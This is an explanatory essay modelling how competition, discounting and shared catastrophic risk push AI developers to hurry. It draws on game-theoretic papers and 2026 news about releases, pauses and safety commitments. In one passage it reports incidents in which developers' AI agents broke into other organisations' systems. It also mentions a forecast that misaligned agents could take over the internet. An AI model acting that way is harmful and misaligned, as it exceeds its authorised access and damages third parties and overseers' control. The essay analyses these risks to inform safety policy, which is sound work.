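# Planning horizons of AI developers under competitive pressure

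## What a planning horizon is and what can shorten it

Suppose an AI developer has finished training a new model and must decide when to release it. It can release the model now, or spend three more months testing whether the model can be made to help with a cyberattack or deceives its users, and fixing any problems it finds. Waiting delays revenue, and a rival may release a better model in the meantime. Most of the benefits of waiting come later, since fixing a flaw now prevents harm next year and tests devised for this model can be reused on its successors. A developer faces the same tradeoff between immediate costs and later benefits when it decides how much to spend on safety research that will take years to produce results.

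In 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed a release for fear of setting off an arms race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later recalled in an interview covered in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* that the company had an early Claude before its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, but released it only after "someone else did". Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months but had clearly hurt the business. A delay of a few months matters more now than it did then. By June 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, both companies were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, so three months of extra testing would span two or three releases by a rival.

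Few developers are in this position. Epoch AI, a research group, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. In September 2026, WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead on capability. People describe these companies as racing partly because they compete for customers and for the capital that pays for computing power. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic a "ruthless commercial race" ahead of their stock-market listings. Fear of China is another reason. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, arguing that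 "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

### Discounting and hazard

A developer's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when weighing the consequences of a decision. There is rarely a sharp cut-off. Developers usually give consequences less weight the later they occur, and two quantities determine how quickly that weight declines.

The discount rate is how much less a decision-maker values a benefit for each unit of time it is delayed. Someone with a discount rate of 10 percent a year values a benefit next year about 10 percent less than the same benefit today, even if both are certain. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event might be a catastrophe or the loss of the developer's place among the leaders.

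The two belong together because a benefit that may never arrive is also worth less today. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, gives the basic result: if the risk of losing a future reward comes at a known, constant hazard rate, a person who is neutral about risk should discount that reward exponentially. The hazard then simply adds to the discount rate. A benefit $B$ that arrives after $T$ years, with discount rate $r$ and hazard $h$, is worth today

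$$V = B\,e^{-(r+h)T}.$$

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a safety benefit of 100 that arrives in three years is worth $100\,e^{-0.3}$, or about 74. If the developer also faces a hazard of 50 percent a year of losing its place, and the benefit is worth nothing to it once that happens, the value drops to $100\,e^{-1.8}$, or about 17. (The hazard applies at each moment to a developer that is still in place, so the chance of losing its place is 39 percent within one year and 78 percent within three.) The hazard shortens the planning horizon, since the delay that halves a benefit's value falls from about seven years to about fourteen months.

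The drop from 74 to 17 depends on two assumptions, and relaxing either makes it smaller. The first is that a developer that loses its place gets nothing from its safety work. It may still get something, if only because its staff live in the same world as everyone else. If it keeps half the benefit, the value is about 45. The second assumption is that the hazard is known to be 50 percent a year, but no one knows the hazard. If the developer thinks 10 percent and 90 percent equally likely, the average is still 50 percent, but the benefit is worth about 30, because at the lower hazard the developer will probably still be in place after three years. Sozou used this kind of uncertainty to explain why people in experiments discount the near future steeply and the far future more gently.

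### Three reasons for the same hurry

Impatience is the simplest reason for a short horizon. The developer or its investors want results soon and give little weight to anything later, regardless of what rivals do.

A patient developer can also have a short planning horizon if it believes that decisive events are near. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI predicted in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement, would arrive by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is less definite, but warns that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If a developer accepts such a forecast, it will place less value on a safety method that will be ready in 2029, because the method may come too late to matter.

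Competition shortens a developer's planning horizon because a developer that loses its position may be unable to collect a later benefit, even if the benefit is as large as ever and there is still time for it to arrive.

Suppose the three months of tests cost 30 today and bring the benefit of 100 in three years. Four developers then compare as follows.

| Developer | Discount rate | Hazard | Value today | Choice |
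|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, no close rival | 10% | none | 74 | test |
| Impatient | 60% | none | 17 | release |
| Expects decisive events soon | 10% | 50%, that events overtake the work | 17 | release |
| Expects to be overtaken | 10% | 50%, that it loses its place | 17 | release |

Early releases made for different reasons can look the same from outside, but the reasons differ in what would change the decision. An enforceable agreement among rivals to slow down together would reduce the risk of being overtaken, but it would leave an impatient developer as hurried as before. There is some evidence of how developers would respond to such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about pausing if every competitor paused too. Hassabis replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed.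 A developer hurried by competition would give that answer, but it is also an easy answer to give while no such agreement is on offer. *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (International Business Times) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched products in the first days of October.

A forecast of near events can also be a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Amodei concluded that developers should hold capability back so that safety work can keep up, which the essay calls pacing, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Such a forecast lowers the value of safety work that will finish after the predicted date and raises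 the value of work that can finish before it. Which effect is larger depends on whether the developer thinks it can delay that date, and a developer with close rivals may well think it cannot.

A developer's competitive position is whether it is ahead of, level with or behind its rivals, and by how much. The natural measure of that distance is the lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability.

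Race exposure means being aware that a race is under way, regardless of one's position in it. A developer can suddenly become exposed by learning that it has a rival, even if its position has not changed.

The same piece of news often both reminds a developer of the race and suggests that it is behind. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one. The rumours could have affected OpenAI in either way, and we can't tell from its reaction alone which mattered.

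### What outsiders can observe instead

Outsiders cannot see a company's discount rate or its estimate of how likely it is to be overtaken, so they have to rely on proxies.

The testing window, the time evaluators have with a model before its release, is the measure closest to the opening decision. But it counts only days, leaving out how much access the evaluators had, what they looked for, and whether a bad result could have stopped the release. A window that shrinks from one model to the next looks like a sign of a shortening horizon, but better automated tests could also shrink it.

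Delays cost money, so they are stronger evidence of a long planning horizon than statements of intent, but they can have many causes. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and Anthropic saw no need to do the same. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were reacting to incidents in which their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which even a developer with no long-term plans would want to stop. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (KTVU) describes a delay of at least six weeks, which is somewhat better evidence of a long horizon because Amodei's stated reason was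 a higher standard of safety. However, Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, so it could afford the delay more easily than most companies.

A developer that commits to pause may not keep the commitment, and the commitment can also distort the evidence that ought to trigger the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for handling catastrophic risks, used to include a promise to pause if Anthropic thought its models unsafe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, said the old commitments had created pressure to underplay what models could do in internal risk assessments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company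 will not follow in practice. If that is right, Anthropic's planning horizon may have been short before the withdrawal made this visible, and the date a policy's text changes is a poor guide to when the horizon changed.

The share of computing power that goes to safety is an attractive measure because it is a number. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026 Anthropic gave safety work 6 percent of its AI research and development compute, and 12 percent of the part that AI agents directed. Infobae adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, so 6 percent of compute could correspond to a much larger share of the staff. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Infobae includes alignment research, the study of models' inner workings and evaluations,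 while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same 6 to 12 percent as going to "safety monitoring". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a basic accounting of compute would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

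Compute shares are also limited as a measure of planning horizons because they do not show how far ahead the work is aimed, and better auditing would not fix this. The monitoring that Constantin describes at OpenAI, for example, adds about 20 percent to compute use but guards against what agents might do today. A research project on models that do not exist yet may use a fraction of that compute and reveal far more about how far ahead a company is looking. The shares may also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* predicts that its figures would shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

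Safety roadmaps with target dates are the closest thing to a written planning horizon. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* presents its public goals as a "forcing function" to get many departments working towards the same end. But the company sets these goals itself and can replace them. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had met its goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. This looks like ordinary good management, but it also shows that a developer can meet a roadmap goal by starting long-term work, well before anyone knows whether the work has succeeded.

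### Risk-taking is something else

Critics accuse AI developers of recklessness more often than of short-sightedness. WYSO reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Taking risks, or accepting a chance of a bad outcome for the sake of a good one, differs from having a short horizon, which means giving little weight to outcomes that come late. Dhami (2021) makes a related distinction in the theory of choice over time, dividing uncertainty into risk and hazard.

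A developer can have a short planning horizon without being willing to take large risks, and the reverse is also possible. A developer that thinks in decades might accept a 5 percent chance of disaster for a technology that could cure diseases for a century. One that looks no further than the next quarter might cancel a release because the model could embarrass it next week. But a shorter horizon makes a gamble look better when the gain comes early and the harm comes late. At the rates in the worked example, a harm of 100 that is three years away counts as only 17, while revenue earned today counts in full.

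When gain and harm stretch over the same future, a firm's discount rate no longer affects how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn more the further they develop a technology, but each step further risks a disaster that ends all profits for good. A firm that takes its rival's technology as fixed should stop once the percentage gain in profit from going on no longer exceeds the hazard of disaster. The discount rate does not appear in that rule because the gain and the loss both affect every later year's profit, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion. Two firms with discount rates of 1 percent and 30 percent, alike in everything else, would stop at the same point. If that point is too dangerous, making the firms more patient would not change it.

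## Why patient developers may still hurry

Patience ought to help rivals hold back. Suppose two developers face each other repeatedly, and each chooses in every round whether to hold back or race. Each earns 3 in a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that races while its rival holds back earns 5 in that round, but the rival then races in every later round, so the developer that raced first earns 1 per round from then on.

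Let $w$ be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding back for good is worth $3/(1-w)$ and cheating is worth $5 + w/(1-w)$, so restraint pays if

$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

A developer that values the next round's earnings at 95 percent of this round's is well above the 0.5 threshold for restraint if a next round is certain. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the race ends in this round, the weight it gives those earnings drops to $0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.38$ and restraint fails, although the developer is exactly as patient as before. Even a developer that did not discount the future at all would cheat if the chance of the race ending exceeded 50 percent.

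If a developer expects a decisive event soon, such as recursive self-improvement settling the race within a year or two, slow safety research is worth less to it. Rivals would also have few chances left to reward its restraint or punish its cheating.

The calculation treats the 60 percent chance of an ending in each round as fixed, but restraint might lower it. At a fixed 60 percent, holding back is worth 4.8 and cheating 5.6. If the chance is instead 60 percent when anyone races and only 20 percent when both hold back, cheating is still worth 5.6, but holding back is worth 12.5. The better choice therefore depends heavily on whether a developer thinks it can postpone the end.

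Developers' payoffs also may not have this shape. In the discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its writer notes that if each side would gain more by winning than it would lose by being beaten, and catastrophe is very unlikely, both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. Patience can't produce restraint in that case, because neither side wants to pause. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues, so the firms face a coordination problem.

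### A race that either firm can stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until each stops permanently. A firm's profit falls as its rival's technology advances. The hazard of disaster depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm that stops while earning a profit of $\pi$ a year holds a stream worth $\pi/r$, where $r$ is its discount rate. Going on for a short time $dt$ raises the whole stream by a proportion $g\,dt$ and risks losing it with probability $\lambda\,dt$, where $\lambda$ is the hazard. If the rival stays where it is, the net gain is

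$$\frac{\pi}{r}\,(g-\lambda)\,dt.$$

The discount rate changes the size of this gain but not its sign, so patient and impatient firms both stop where $g$ falls to $\lambda$.

To see what competition adds, suppose two firms divide a fixed pot of profit according to how far they have developed their technology. After $t_1$ and $t_2$ years of development, the first firm's share is

$$\frac{e^{t_1}}{e^{t_1}+e^{t_2}}.$$

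The proportional gain from continuing then equals the rival's share, since that is all that is left to take. Let the hazard be $0.05t$ per year, where $t$ is the position of the more advanced firm.

A firm whose rival never started developing soon has little left to win. Its gain falls to $1/(e^t+1)$, which equals the hazard at a $t$ of about 2.1. When two firms stay level, each still has half the prize left to win however far they have gone, so their gain stays at 0.5, and the hazard doesn't reach 0.5 until $t$ is 10. The chance of disaster along the way is 11 percent for a technology developed to 2.1 and 92 percent for one developed to 10.

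Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always stops between these two bounds, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. It does not stop before 2.1, because the last firm still going has at least as much to gain from continuing as a firm whose rival is stuck at the start. Neither firm goes past 10, because by then a firm would want to stop even if its rival were certain to stand still, which is the most favourable case for continuing. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so the first to stop loses nothing.

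The example isolates the contest incentive, which is the gain from speeding up that comes only from better odds of beating a rival. The total prize is fixed, so two firms that both went to 10 would each hold half of it, as they did at the start, after running a 92 percent risk of losing everything. If profits responded twice as strongly to technology, the upper bound would double to 20.

The discount rate affects where the firms stop between the two bounds, though not the bounds themselves. In this example they always stop before 10, because a firm that stops a little early loses some of its share but also leads its rival to stop sooner. Suppose both firms know in advance which of them will stop first. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the first firm stops a little before 3.5 and its rival at about 4.6, with a 42 percent chance of disaster. At a rate of 30 percent, they stop at about 6.3 and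 6.9, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. Patience therefore lowers the risk in this example, but the patient firms still run almost four times the risk that a firm with no active rival would accept.

Patience matters much more if the danger outlasts the race. A trained model can still do harm after its developer has stopped improving it, and Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard stays at its highest level for good. Stopping no longer buys safety; it only keeps the hazard from rising further. A firm should then stop once its proportional gain is no larger than

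$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard rises with further development. In the example, level firms with a discount rate below 10 percent would meet this condition at the very start. Above 10 percent they would never meet it, and the upper bound disappears. A large hazard that has stopped growing also encourages a firm to continue, because it has little future left to protect.

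Permanent stopping is another strong assumption. The sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms choose their speed at every moment, including a pause, and in that model a lower discount rate favours pacing over racing. The simple stopping rule therefore does not show that patience never matters.

### Slow news and distrust

AI developers cannot see directly whether a rival has stopped training. When one firm stops, a rival that does not yet know keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, meaning that neither firm would gain by stopping first.

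In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and a rival's progress erodes them at 25 percent a year. The hazard rate is 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, racing forever is self-enforcing only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. This threshold falls as firms become more impatient, to 5 years at a discount rate of 30 percent, because a firm that stops first bears the cost before it benefits from its rival stopping in response.

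Developers who release models every few weeks would surely notice within 15 years that a rival had given up, so slow news alone doesn't explain well why they keep racing, at least when the danger is this high. At a 10 percent discount rate, the limit in this example never falls below 5 years as long as the hazard exceeds the 50 percent rate at which profits grow. A smaller problem remains even when news travels faster. Each firm would rather stop second, so both keep racing past the point where they should have stopped, for roughly as long as the news takes to arrive.

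Distrust can be more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop, whatever anyone else does. A firm that stops first then risks both that its rival will keep going regardless and that the news won't get through. Fudenberg and Koh find that below a certain level of trust, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change on its own) ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop together at once or race forever. At high trust, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

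With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the lowest zone covers firms that put the chance of a willing rival below about 9 percent. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If each firm puts the chance at 50 percent, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent. These levels of trust are low because racing in this example is close to suicidal. Trust matters most when the danger only slightly outweighs the gain. At a lower hazard of 60 percent a year, which is still above the growth rate of profits, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the firms put the chance of a willing rival at 38 percent or more.

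Better monitoring doesn't always help. With the original numbers and trust at about 8 percent, the firms can stop together if news of a rival's actions takes a little over 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. That delay is short enough for a firm to risk racing on while it waits for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. If news takes less than seven months, a rival that is willing to stop will respond so quickly that stopping first is worth the risk.

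### The hazard externality and the contest

In these examples, a firm can hope that stopping will prompt another firm to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a harsher race, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would harm every player equally. Because a player would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed, the harm doesn't affect its choice between the two. Firms may then invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money by doing so. This depends on whether a firm's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival will cause it anyway, even a firm that cares a great deal about the distant future has no reason to wait.

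In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a middle case in which each developer adds its own part of the danger, and tries to measure how much of the hurry each motive explains. Three labs each choose a share of their computing power to put into capability research. They keep that share fixed throughout a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its own business and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value.

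These are patient labs. Their discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means the labs spend longer running dangerous systems at each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. When the labs are moving at full speed, it is 8.3 percent, enough to lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. Each additional month of delay is worth less, and the labs stop slowing down when its value has fallen to what they lose by waiting.

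When the three labs act under a common rule, a month of delay reduces the prize's value to each lab by only 0.25 percent, through discounting. All three are delayed equally, so their odds of winning the prize don't change.

A lab choosing for itself faces the hazard externality. By slowing down it makes all three labs' stakes safer, but it counts only its own, a third of the benefit. It bears the full cost of its own delay. A month must therefore be worth three times as much before the lab will wait, or 0.75 percent. The contest then adds far more. A month's delay that rivals do not share worsens a lab's odds of the prize, at a cost of 2.5 percent of what it expects to earn, and the externality triples that as well. With $N$ labs, a discount rate $r$, a prize that makes up a share $\pi$ of the industry's value and a contest sensitivity $\kappa$, a racing lab waits only if the value of a month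 is at least

$$\underbrace{r}_{0.25\%}+\underbrace{(N-1)\,r}_{0.50\%}+\underbrace{\kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi}_{7.5\%}\approx 8.3\%.$$

The last two terms in the sum grow with the number of labs. A lab that did not discount the future at all would still demand 7.5 percent. Making the labs more patient hardly changes their behaviour, because impatience contributes almost nothing to the sum.

The table compares the race with what happens when one or both forces are missing.

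| Arrangement | Value of a month needed to wait | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the harm its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

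The 69 months shouldn't be read as a forecast of what an agreement would achieve. Research at 0.06 percent of compute is close to a halt, and the takeoff finishes at all only because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. The calculation omits foreign rivals and customers' losses from the delay. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, its best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

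A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the common-rule share by itself, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect without a common rule. When Gan makes every lab devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the labs put all the rest into research, and the risk falls to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4 percent. By this logic, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

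In the model, the three labs slow down to the pace of the common rule if each immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, because each lab's research moves all three forward together. This shows that the labs in the model hurry because of what they can win from one another. Full publication is less useful as a policy than as a test of this mechanism, since actual releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

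### How much of the contest is built in

The contest's share of the danger depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality, because the two forces multiply each other. An externality that triples every private gain from speed does far more harm when there is a prize to win. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction to the common rule's 6 percent. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent, which is a fairer figure but still a convention.

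The contest also explains less if the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Contest's share of the reduction in risk | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, the hazard externality is on average the larger of the two. Labs will take a moderate risk for a smaller prize than they would need to take a greater risk.

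The more serious doubt is that Gan infers the 7.5 percent instead of measuring how strongly the market rewards a head start. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, finds that a month is worth 8.3 percent at that speed, subtracts the 0.75 percent that discounting and the hazard externality can explain, and attributes the remainder to the contest. That remainder would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as a founder's ambition or fear of China.

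Optimism about the risk would also make labs hurry. The labs in the model believe they face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so they need a strong incentive to race. Labs that put the chance at 10 percent would hurry even without competition. A month at the assumed speed would be worth only 0.63 percent to them, less than the 0.75 percent they would demand before waiting, so discounting and the externality alone would push them beyond that speed. The same is true of any estimate below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but those surveys cover AI development in general, and a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous.

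The inputs are no more certain. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies all come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project. It offers them explicitly "for the sake of example" and says its writers are highly uncertain about both the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan likewise presents the results as a scenario rather than as estimates.

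The model does not assume an extreme contest, which counts in its favour. A lab with a year's head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. Its chance against two evenly matched rivals is 55 percent, compared with a third if all three labs are level. Many people in the industry would probably consider that too small an advantage for a year's lead. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value, with the sensitivity held fixed, cuts research to 8 percent of compute and the risk to 49 percent, but removing the contest first still closes 86 percent of the remaining gap. *Information Hazards in AI Races* uses a different model and similarly finds that races in which a small lead brings a larger chance of victory are at least as dangerous as others under most assumptions, and sometimes more so. This supports the existence of a contest incentive but does not measure its size.

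If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes labs settle on 50 percent research. The same 75 percent danger then falls within fewer months, so each month spent at a dangerous level adds more risk, and hurrying through has a safety benefit of its own. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their compute into research would do better to slow almost to a stop or go at full speed than to match them. The median forecasts that Gan cites for the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this fast is a realistic possibility.

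The assumption about speed fails there, but the incentive to race remains. If the contest sensitivity is held at the value that fitted the 18-month case, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows. The contest still explains about 65 percent of the gap on average.

A more basic restriction is that the labs choose their speed only once. They cannot reward a rival's restraint, as the players in the repeated game can, or stop when a rival stops, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. A lab also cannot change its pace if it finds itself ahead or behind during the takeoff.

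## Leading, level or behind: the effect of competitive position

How much a month of delay lowers a developer's chance of winning depends on its place in the race. Suppose some extra effort would raise a developer's chance from 50 to 55 percent when it is level with its only rival. If that effort always improves its odds by the same proportion, a developer with a 10 percent chance would rise only to about 12 percent, and one with a 90 percent chance to about 92. Competitive pressure is how much a little more effort adds to the chance of winning while the rival's effort stays the same. It is highest between close rivals, almost zero once one of them is so far ahead that effort hardly matters, and zero in a lottery, however large the prize. A developer could spend three months getting ahead instead of testing, so testing lowers its chance of winning most when competitive pressure is highest.

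### Races for a patent

Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s by studying firms that race for a patent, where the first to invent gets the patent and the others get nothing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when such a race stays competitive. In their simplest case, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and two firms that both kept going to the end would each expect a loss. If one firm starts slightly earlier, it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The other firm foresees that it would have to give up then, so it gives up at once. A one-day head start is enough, even though the follower would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

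A follower keeps racing if it has a chance of overtaking the leader. It can have one when research comes in stages, because it can jump ahead by making a preliminary discovery first, or when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, Fudenberg and colleagues find that close rivals compete hard and a firm drops out only when it has fallen far enough behind. AI developers seem closer to these cases than to the simplest case, since they work on unreleased models that rivals cannot see, and a new training method can put a follower in front. They also have less reason to drop out, because a developer in third place can still sell its models.

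*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) add that the leader does more research than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. The leader's extra effort depends on how much each would gain or lose if they drew level. The slope alone doesn't explain it, because the slope is about as flat for a clear leader as for a clear follower.

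*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes a laboratory game in which two players race to 16 points for a prize of 20. In each round a player can stand still for free, advance one point at a cost of 0.2 or advance two points at a cost of 0.8, and both get a bonus point if both pay to advance. The theory predicts that players who start level will both choose two points every round, share the prize and end up with 5.2 each. If one starts two points ahead, it predicts that the other will give up and the leader will advance one point at a time, ending up with 17.2. The leader would therefore lose 12 if the follower drew level at the start, but the follower would gain only about 5, because it would have to invest heavily for a share of the prize.

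A follower that doesn't give up may gamble. Suppose a developer is three months behind shortly before the race ends, and second place is worth nothing. If it works carefully, it will stay three months behind and lose. A shortcut has a 20 percent chance of gaining it six months and an 80 percent chance of setting it back by six. On average the shortcut sets the follower back 3.6 months, but it raises the chance of winning from zero to 20 percent. A developer three months ahead would be foolish to take the same shortcut, because its chance of winning would fall from near certainty to 20 percent. Skipping safety tests can be this kind of gamble. It appeals less to a follower if a failure would hurt much more than losing the race, and a follower with a healthy business has more to lose than one facing bankruptcy.

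### Evidence from companies and laboratories

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for these effects in 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition until margins thinned to about the median industry's, then fell as competition increased further.

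Aghion and colleagues explain the curve by firms' technological position relative to their rivals. Competition reduces the profits of firms that are technologically level, so these firms have more to gain by innovating to escape it. A laggard earns little to begin with, and competition mostly reduces what it would earn after catching up. Consistent with this, the curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically closer together. Aghion and colleagues also used privatisations, merger rulings and the European single market to check that competition was causing the change in patenting, since successful innovation can also reduce competition.

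Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, judge that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well in later studies, but they list a study of American firms that found a negative relationship and one of Spanish firms that found a positive one. The American result would fit the theory if British firms were closer together technologically than American ones, though the datasets also differ. Patents measure inventions, and a firm can produce more inventions by cutting corners or by hiring more people, which have very different implications for safety.

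Experiments can set each player's position directly. When Kassab and Xie had 94 people play 470 of their races, average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was about 1.7 for level players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. This order matches the theory, but the theory also predicts that followers two or more points behind will stop investing altogether, and people gave up less readily than that. Some of the followers' effort may come from rounds in which they were only one point behind, when the theory allows them to keep investing. Kassab and Xie also note that an earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002) found neither extra investment by leaders nor the predicted response to the size of the gap.

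The effect of competitive position also depends on the time left in a race. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which stronger competition raised research spending by level players and lowered it among laggards, especially when the time horizon was short. A likely reason is that a laggard has to catch up before it can get ahead, so a short race may end before its spending is rewarded. Because the experimenters set the time horizon, the result shows how the horizon affects spending but not how competition changes the horizon.

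### When a leader should wait

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a shared danger that the races above lack. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between zero and one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed within that range. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge. Once the more capable firm passes that level, both firms face a hazard of disaster that would end their profits for good, and the hazard may grow as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens. The hazard lasts until safety knowledge catches up, so a pause does not remove it at once.

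Suppose both firms are level and exactly on the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$. If both race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$. If both pace, advancing only at the safety speed $g$, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and they face no danger. With a discount rate $r$ and a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the threshold, the two futures are worth, as multiples of current yearly profit,

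$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

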